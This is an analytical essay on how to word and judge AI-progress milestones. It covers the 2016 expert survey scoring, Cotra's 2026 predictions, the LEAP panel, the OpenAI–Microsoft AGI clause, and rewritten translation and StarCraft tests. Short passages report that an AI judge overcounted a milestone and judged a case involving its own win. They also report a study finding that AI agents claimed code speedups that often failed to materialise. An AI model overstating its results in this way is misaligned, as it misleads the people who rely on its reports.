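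The scorer concluded that the experts, who scored 0.21, had forecast fairly well. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), which is some evidence that they were not badly biased in either direction. However, giving every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the comparison shows that the experts' success was modest.

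### Why the judges disagreed

One disagreement came from a mistake about the comparison group. The reader who had objected on StarCraft was preparing a similar scorecard and planned to count speech transcription as not met because AI was still worse than the best human transcribers. But the task required only typical human performance. After rereading the task description, the reader accepted all the scorer's verdicts but remained unsure about translation.

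The reader and the scorer had disagreed about translation from the start. The reader counted the milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The scorer had asked three friends, two of whom matched the people described in the milestone: fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation. All three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. Another commenter found AI's translations between English and Italian usually better than their own, but poor with idioms.

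None of these people compared translations blind, and the friends were judging their own work. Later studies support the reader's verdict, but they tested newer systems, so they can't show who was right in early 2023. With so little evidence, "unclear" would have been the best answer for both judges, but a Brier score can't be calculated from that answer.

The wording of one programming task could be read in two ways, and no evidence could settle which was right. The system had to write a sorting program when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. OpenAI's Codex could write such programs, but it had learned from public code that includes many of them. A member of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, thought this broke the condition. The scorer took "given" to refer to what the system receives after training, and counted the task as met.

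Researchers who answer surveys also judge milestones indirectly, because someone who forecasts that a task will become feasible in five years must think it isn't feasible yet. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent placed several tasks years in the future, though the scorer counted them as already met. Some respondents had probably not heard of the latest results, and others may have read the wording more strictly than the scorer did. The survey had no question about this, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about what AI could do and how much was about what the wording meant.

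### Feasible or publicly shown?

The survey asked when a leading lab could do a task within a year if it chose to. The scorer instead checked whether anyone had publicly done it by February 2023. To allow for the year a lab would need, the scorer went back one year, from six and a half years after the survey to five and a half. This did not account for labs that never tried the task, or that succeeded without announcing it.

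The scorer's ten tasks are therefore closer to a minimum than a best estimate. The mobile game Angry Birds is the clearest case of a neglected task. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best human players within six years. Nobody had done it by 2023, and the scorer thought this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried. When a reader asked how many of the tasks labs could have managed with a year's effort, the scorer guessed a 40% to 50% chance that they would have achieved two of four: Angry Birds, an Atari challenge, folding laundry, and learning Go from fewer games.

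The effect of overlooking a feasible task depends on its forecast. Counting Angry Birds as feasible would leave the Brier score unchanged, because the scorer's method rounded its forecast to 50%. But most of the 32 tasks had forecasts of 10%, and if any of those were feasible without the scorer knowing, the experts' true score would be worse.

StarCraft shows how much the two standards can differ. Another reader thought that either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar had played with limits on its speed, and the reader saw no reason why a version without them couldn't beat the champions, or why a lab couldn't train a second program to convert the screen image into the data AlphaStar needed. This is a decent argument that the task was feasible, but it is no evidence that anybody had done it.

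People who work at the labs are best placed to judge what is feasible. Outsiders can judge public demonstrations much more reliably than feasibility. The gap between what is feasible and what labs have shown has probably widened since 2023, because many of the mathematical results of 2026 came from unreleased models.

### Ten predictions and two AI assistants

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would do by the end of the year. Each of five areas had an easier task, with about an 80% chance, and a harder one, with about 20%. Cotra scored them in August, delegating much of the work to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and published the verdicts on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

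| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict in August | Harder task (20%) | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not met, but close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
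| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Met "in spirit" |

The Olympiad was the easiest to judge, since several systems scored 42 out of 42. The child's party was much harder. Fable thought an AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it, while Sol thought the prediction had probably not come true yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but noted that an AI might be able to organise one with more effort and money than anyone wants to spend on a child's party, so the task may be feasible even though nobody has shown it. For the wedding, Cotra took the lack of examples as strong evidence that the milestone had not been reached, because people would pay for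 such a service and news of the first one would spread.

At first, Fable also counted the four-minute film as made. When Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the two models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for an example is a useful check on any judge, especially a language model, which may take a company's advertising as proof that its product works. Fable had a conflict of interest in one case, since its own win at a Pokémon game was part of the evidence, although Cotra made the final decision.

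People argued most about the mathematics paper. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, with formal checks, and Cotra announced that the prediction had failed. Several people replied that AI could not yet explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra accepted that this made the verdict ambiguous, but judged the task beaten "in spirit" because the prediction made in January had mainly been about the mathematics.

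The objectors were right about the wording, which said "write a paper". Experts complained later in the year about badly written AI papers, which suggests that the objectors were right about the facts too. Cotra knows best what Cotra meant, but other people can't check a private intention, and a forecaster who can appeal to one has some freedom to choose the result. A 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the task is met and 0.04 if it isn't, so this one verdict would change the average over ten predictions by 0.06, more than twice the change that followed the reversals in the 2016 scoring.

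Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected in January. The figure is an impression based on ten tasks, several of them undecided. Cotra also warned that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, which would make progress on the list look faster than progress in general.

### Putting it to a vote

Forecasters can agree to accept the opinion of a group rather than one person. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to regularly survey more than 300 experts, along with 60 forecasters with strong records and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, for example, AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid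 scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures on its own.

Which scenario "best matches" the world is a matter of judgement, so the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in 2030. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted a share of votes, which is not a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress, 40% moderate and 30% slow. The expert should answer 30% for rapid progress, even though they believe it has no chance of winning the vote. The two numbers are sure to agree only if the panel will be unanimous, because the share is then either 0% or 100%, and its average equals the probability that it is 100%.

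Even then, the question was confusing, and people who held the same view may have answered it differently. One critic imagined an expert who sees a 51% chance of an AI revolution so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress. That expert could answer 51%, the average of the possible vote shares, or 100%, the more likely share.

After critics explained the problem in November 2025, the institute changed its report in early December. It now states, clumsily but correctly, that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the method itself, which gives a definite result to a question with no objective answer and so lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. That is an advantage, but the reward is for predicting what other panellists will say rather than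 for being right about AI.

The critic thought the slow scenario already described something close to AGI and was far too ambitious as a minimum. The author replied that some people thought AI had already reached it. Both were describing the same technology in the same month. If panellists disagree as much when they vote in 2030, the result will depend partly on who is still on the panel.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

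A panel's verdict can also be worth a lot of money. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI kept the right to withhold its technology once it reached AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which work counts, how many jobs make "most", or who decides.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that, according to documents reported in 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had privately defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accountants could judge whether that threshold had been met. But profit is a strange proxy for intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product, and a brilliant system that people used for free would not qualify.

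On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a different solution, in which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Several rights depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
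- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last until AGI.

OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim, so an independent panel made sense. But the announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a group could decide at all.

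The panel is not known to have given a verdict. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) published new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

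Brockman's remarks in September 2026 therefore had no effect on the contract. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments would have depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI and Microsoft had since decided that fixed dates were a better basis for a contract than experts' opinion on AGI, which suggests they had little trust in anyone's ability to judge it.

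### Moving the goalposts

People who are excited by AI often accuse sceptics of changing the standard once a machine has met it. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that when machines master something we thought uniquely human, we downgrade it to a mechanical skill. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, chess mattered less in discussions of intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, and the news attracted little attention.

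Sometimes the charge is fair, because people add a new condition only after a machine has met the old ones. But a success can also show that the test was a poor proxy. People had taken chess as a sign of general thinking, but Deep Blue could play championship chess and do nothing else. It was reasonable to learn from that result that chess requires less general intelligence than people had supposed.

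We can tell these apart by comparing the objection with what people wrote before the result. If they had already stated the missing condition, the objector is applying the original standard. If they hadn't, the objector should concede the milestone and dispute only its significance. That dispute is reasonable if the objector can name an ability that people expected to come with success, and a test shows that the machine lacks it. It looks more like a refusal to concede if the objector can't name such a test, or if most people would also fail it.

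| Result | Objection | Was the condition there beforehand? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | It can do nothing but play chess | No | The chess milestone stands; chess was a poor proxy for thinking |
| AlphaStar beats professionals | It clicked too fast | Only in the draft of the 2016 milestone | Not a reason to reject the final wording, but relevant to claims about strategy |
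| AlphaStar beats professionals | It did not play from video | Yes | A valid reason to count the milestone as not met |
| AI settles open problems in mathematics | It can't write the paper | Yes, in Cotra's prediction | A valid objection, even if the prediction came true in spirit |
| Astra nearly completes ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzle games are much simpler than the real world | Yes; ARC Prize had said that a top score would not prove AGI | Not moving the goalposts |

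ARC Prize also set a good example by acknowledging that Astra had surpassed human parity on one measure. Before launching the benchmark, it had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games, but Astra needed fewer. However, the organisation has now produced three generations of the benchmark and plans more. Each may be a fair test, but the series can never finally confirm that the milestone has been reached unless ARC Prize says what result would end it.

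A fair objection can also become outdated. In November 2025 Scientific American noted that AI still struggled with complex reasoning, which was a legitimate reason to doubt that passing the Turing test meant much. A year later, AI had settled open questions in mathematics that experts had failed to answer, so anyone who still doubted the test's significance would need a different reason.

Enthusiasts can change the standard too, by making it easier to meet. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which someone could at least try to test job by job, while Brockman's "spiritual concept" sets no particular requirement. Someone who held OpenAI to the charter in September 2026 was not changing the standard, however impressive Astra was.

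## How can a milestone be worded so that it can be judged?

A milestone should be worded so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether a result meets it. Second Thoughts sets four requirements. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate. Meeting it should indicate a real effect on the economy or society. It should describe the ability people care about, not a proxy for it. And it should exclude *degenerate solutions*, which satisfy the wording but miss its purpose.

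Few milestones meet all four. The essay's author proposed about ten and thought only two did: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and having a robot do laundry in a stranger's house. Even of these, neither seems to fully qualify, because a contest is a proxy for research, and the robot has to succeed "consistently, in several different houses", without a stated number of houses or success rate.

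### A book by a computer

The essay's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, the 1984 book credited to the program Racter. Its publisher, Warner, advertised it as the first book ever written by a computer, so anyone waiting for "a book by a computer" could have declared the milestone met.

*Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard* (Henrickson, 2021) reconstructs how people made the book *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* with a program called Racter. Racter strung words together at random, following rules of grammar and some information about which of its 2,400 words made sense together. It also inserted ready-made sentences and proverbs. William Chamberlain, one of Racter's two creators, wrote in the book's introduction that nobody had edited the text except for spelling. But Chamberlain had chosen and ordered the passages,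 and an artist had illustrated them with collages that helped readers find a meaning. Chamberlain did not consider Racter to be AI, because it couldn't learn.

A more careful wording could have excluded the book by requiring the program to write a whole book in one attempt, with nobody picking out the good parts, and a publisher to accept it without knowing that a machine wrote it. Second Thoughts similarly suggests ignoring any theorem or invention that people would publish only because an AI produced it. The 2016 list, as published by AI Impacts, instead requires a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* best-seller list. Sales are easy to check, but a book like Racter's could sell well as a curiosity.

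### Tasks that change when AI can do them

The surest way to measure real impact is to use real work, but the work that remains changes as AI improves. Second Thoughts calls milestones with this problem "self-polluting" and gives the example of measuring the share of open issues in public software projects that an AI can resolve. Suppose a project receives 100 issues a month and AI can resolve 60 of them. Developers will soon have AI resolve those 60, leaving mostly the other 40 and similar issues from earlier months on the open list. Testing the same AI on that list will then give a success rate near zero. If a better AI can resolve 90, developers will clear those too, and the rate will soon be near zero again.

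Some evidence suggests that this sorting happens. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), the maintainers of OpenCode, a coding agent, resolve issues in a median of 0.82 days but have closed only 54% of them. The paper suggests that they quickly resolve the most solvable issues and defer the rest. The figures don't show how much of the work AI did, but a test on the 3,965 issues still open would leave out those already closed.

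One workaround is to measure the share of closed issues that AI resolved without human help. That share can rise as AI improves, but it can't measure one particular new model. This method also treats closing an issue as resolving it. In December 2025, the maintainers of the code editor VS Code, helped by bots, closed 5,951 issues in a clear-out of old reports.

A fix that maintainers accept may still not work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, tested 30 accepted changes that AI agents claimed made software faster. Only 18 delivered what the agents claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and found that they needed later fixes more often than changes by people did. METR also says that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write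 and review more code.

AI also adds to the number of issues. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports and found that the share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose AI resolves 40 of 100 closed issues. If it then finds and fixes 50 more bugs, its share rises to 90 of 150, or 60%, even though it has resolved no more of the original issues.

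Freelance work changes in a similar way. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which demand for freelance writing fell 30% after ChatGPT's release. Across the studies it reviews, the remaining jobs in exposed fields tended to be more complex and better paid. AI's success rate on currently advertised jobs could therefore stay flat while AI took over more and more of the old ones.

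A milestone based on which jobs disappear would confuse AI's abilities with changes in what clients want, because AI does not always remove the jobs it can do. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. In 43 of 63 categories, relatively heavy ChatGPT use went with a shrinking share of job posts, or relatively light use with a growing share. The other 20 categories went against this pattern.

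The alternative is to keep the tasks fixed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that Upwork freelancers completed in an average of 28.9 hours each. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Because the projects stayed the same, the rise can't come from a change in the market. But a fixed set gradually becomes less like the work clients pay for.

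Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. If this figure dates from the launch, when nearly every project failed, it is less reassuring than it seems, because two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

### Precise and loose wording

Precise wording makes a milestone easier to judge, but also easier to meet in a way nobody intended. "Beat StarCraft's strongest built-in opponent in nine games out of ten" leaves little to dispute, but a program could qualify by exploiting one flaw in that opponent. "Play StarCraft as well as a good human" excludes such a program, but people could disagree about who counts as a good player.

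One milestone on the 2016 list is a high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a reader in 2023 thought ChatGPT could already do this, because teachers were seeing suspiciously good work from their students. The scorer replied that a teacher had judged two ChatGPT essays below average. Another commenter had ChatGPT write an essay on the survey's own example, whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who taught history gave the essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not quite a high mark. This evidence didn't settle whether ChatGPT had met the milestone, because the wording doesn't specify the pupils' age, the grade, the number of essays or who marks them.

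Extra conditions can prevent many such disputes. A limit on cost is easy to forget, but without one, an AI may succeed only by using far more computing than anyone would pay for. Ajeya Cotra noted in the original version of the ten predictions for 2026, published on Planned Obsolescence, that a precise wording would need such a limit. Where it mattered, Cotra assumed a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person for the same task.

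### Are clearly specified tasks easier for AI?

Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI. If so, any list of clear milestones will overstate general progress, even if every milestone on it is judged correctly.

One good reason to expect this is that developers can train an AI directly on tasks that a program can mark. Another is that a clear task tends to come with all the information it requires, whereas a wedding planner has to find out what the couple want and cope when the caterer cancels. Cotra's results fit this explanation, since AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics but nowhere near planning a wedding. Second Thoughts makes a similar comparison between chess and the bar exam, where progress often beat expectations, and self-driving cars, which took longer than people predicted.

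Clear wording alone doesn't make a task easy. Assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest runners over 5 kilometres are among the clearest tasks on the 2016 list, but the scorer found that AI had publicly done neither by February 2023. The scorer did count as met the much vaguer task of giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer. Clear wording probably matters less than whether a machine can practise the task easily and check the results automatically, which is possible in mathematics but much harder with a robot on a city street.

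The Remote Labor Index favours well-specified jobs. It narrowed 550 projects down to 240, partly by checking that they were complete and reproducible, and left out work that involves talking to the client. Even so, the best system at launch failed 97.5% of the projects.

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 are weaker evidence against the idea that clear tests exaggerate AI's usefulness. They were too high for nearly every benchmark and far too low for AI companies' revenue, which the 421 survey respondents also greatly underestimated. If clear tests did exaggerate AI's usefulness, we might expect the opposite errors. However, customers may be paying mostly for well-specified work such as programming, and a forecasting error also depends on what the forecaster expected.

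The effect is probably real for work done on a computer, but nobody has measured its size. One partial remedy is to draw tasks at random from a broad field of work, including unclear ones, and have judges decide whether the AI succeeded.

### The translation milestone, rewritten

In the 2016 wording, the milestone is translation "about as good" as that of a fluent but unskilled bilingual. A fuller version could read: by 31 December 2027, one AI system translates about as well as fluent bilinguals who have never trained or worked as translators, under the following rules.

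| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | For each language, 40 adults who use it and English daily. They may use dictionaries but not AI. |
| Languages | English paired with Arabic, Chinese, Czech, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, with half the documents in each direction. |
| Sample | 400 whole documents per language, 50 from each of eight types: news, fiction, e-mails, instructions, official letters, product pages, social media and transcribed speech. The organisers draw them at random from texts that are newer than the system's training data and are not themselves translations. |
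| Limits on the system | One attempt, no human help, and no higher cost than the bilingual's pay. |
| Judges | Three professional translators per document, with no ties to the developer. They compare both translations with the source, without knowing who made which, and vote. No majority means a tie. They also mark serious errors, meaning any that could cause a reader harm or loss. |
| Passing | Leaving out ties, the machine's share of wins is significantly above 40% in at least eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech, and in at least six types of text. The share of its documents with a serious error is at most two percentage points above the bilinguals'. |
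| Borderline case | If the machine wins more than 40% in a language but too few to pass, the judges compare 400 more documents, and all 800 decide. If it still falls short, that language counts as failed. |
| No test by the deadline | The question is void. |

The 40% is one interpretation of "about as good". If 340 of the 400 documents in a language produce a preference, the machine must win at least 152 of them, or 45%. A machine exactly as good as the bilinguals everywhere would meet the language requirement about 93% of the time, even without the extra documents. Raising the 40% to 45% would require about four times as many documents for the same reliability.

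We can apply the rule to Microsoft's 2018 Chinese-to-English system. When professionals judged the adequacy of whole articles for Läubli and colleagues, the system won 74 of 178 preferences, or 42%. The rule would require 83, so the result is borderline and more documents are needed. The system was also compared with professional translators, and might have done better against amateurs. The correct verdict in 2018 would have been "not shown". Microsoft claimed more than that, but the verdict doesn't mean that the system was worse than an ordinary bilingual.

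The test would still miss a lot. Short documents can't show whether a name stays the same throughout a long book, and none of the eight types requires specialist legal or medical knowledge. The limit on serious errors works only if the judges notice them, and raters in the Last Translation Benchmark overlooked some until they read a rule describing the problem. The test also takes a lot of work, since bilinguals have to translate at least 4,000 documents and the judges have to give 12,000 verdicts.

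### The StarCraft milestone, rewritten

The StarCraft milestone is easier to test because the game's rules determine who wins. A fuller version could read: by 31 December 2027, one AI program wins at least half its StarCraft II games against the ten best human players, under the following rules.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | The top ten players in a named world ranking on the day the developer enters the program. If one declines, the next in the ranking steps in, down to 20th place. |
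| Input and controls | Only the video and sound of the screen, with a delay of 200 milliseconds. The program acts through a simulated mouse and keyboard. |
| Speed | At most 30 actions in any five seconds, on the game's own counter. |
| Preparation | The program stays unchanged after entry. Each player gets 50 practice games against it, and prize money for every win in the match. |
| Sample | 20 games per player, 200 in all, on maps drawn at random from the current tournament set. The program may specialise in one race, as professionals do. |
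| Judges | A tournament organiser with no ties to the developer, who publishes all recordings and input logs. |
| Passing | At least 106 wins. With 94 or fewer, the program fails. |
| Borderline case | With 95 to 105 wins, each player plays ten more games, and the program needs 150 wins out of 300. The players replay any draw or technical failure. |
| No match by the deadline | The question is void. |

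If the odds are the same in every game, a program with a true win rate of 45% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 55% would pass about 96% of the time. The speed limit is 360 actions per minute, slightly above the peaks of 200 to 350 that Korzekwa found for most professionals during fights. This version is harder than the 2016 wording, which had no speed limit. DeepMind's limit for AlphaStar counted several commands as one action, which using the game's own counter prevents.

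AlphaStar's 10 wins in 11 games against the professionals TLO and MaNa would not meet the milestone. The program received a list of units instead of video, it exceeded the speed limit in bursts during fights, and the players faced a different version in each game. Neither opponent is known to have been in the world's top ten. Anyone can check these points without first deciding what makes a match between a person and a machine fair.

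A program that passed could still have a weakness like that of the Go program KataGo, because 50 practice games may be too few to find one. A void result would be little evidence about feasibility, since the labs may not care about StarCraft. The rewritten milestone also fails one of the four requirements, and no rewording can fix this, because beating ten professionals at a video game would have little direct effect on the economy.
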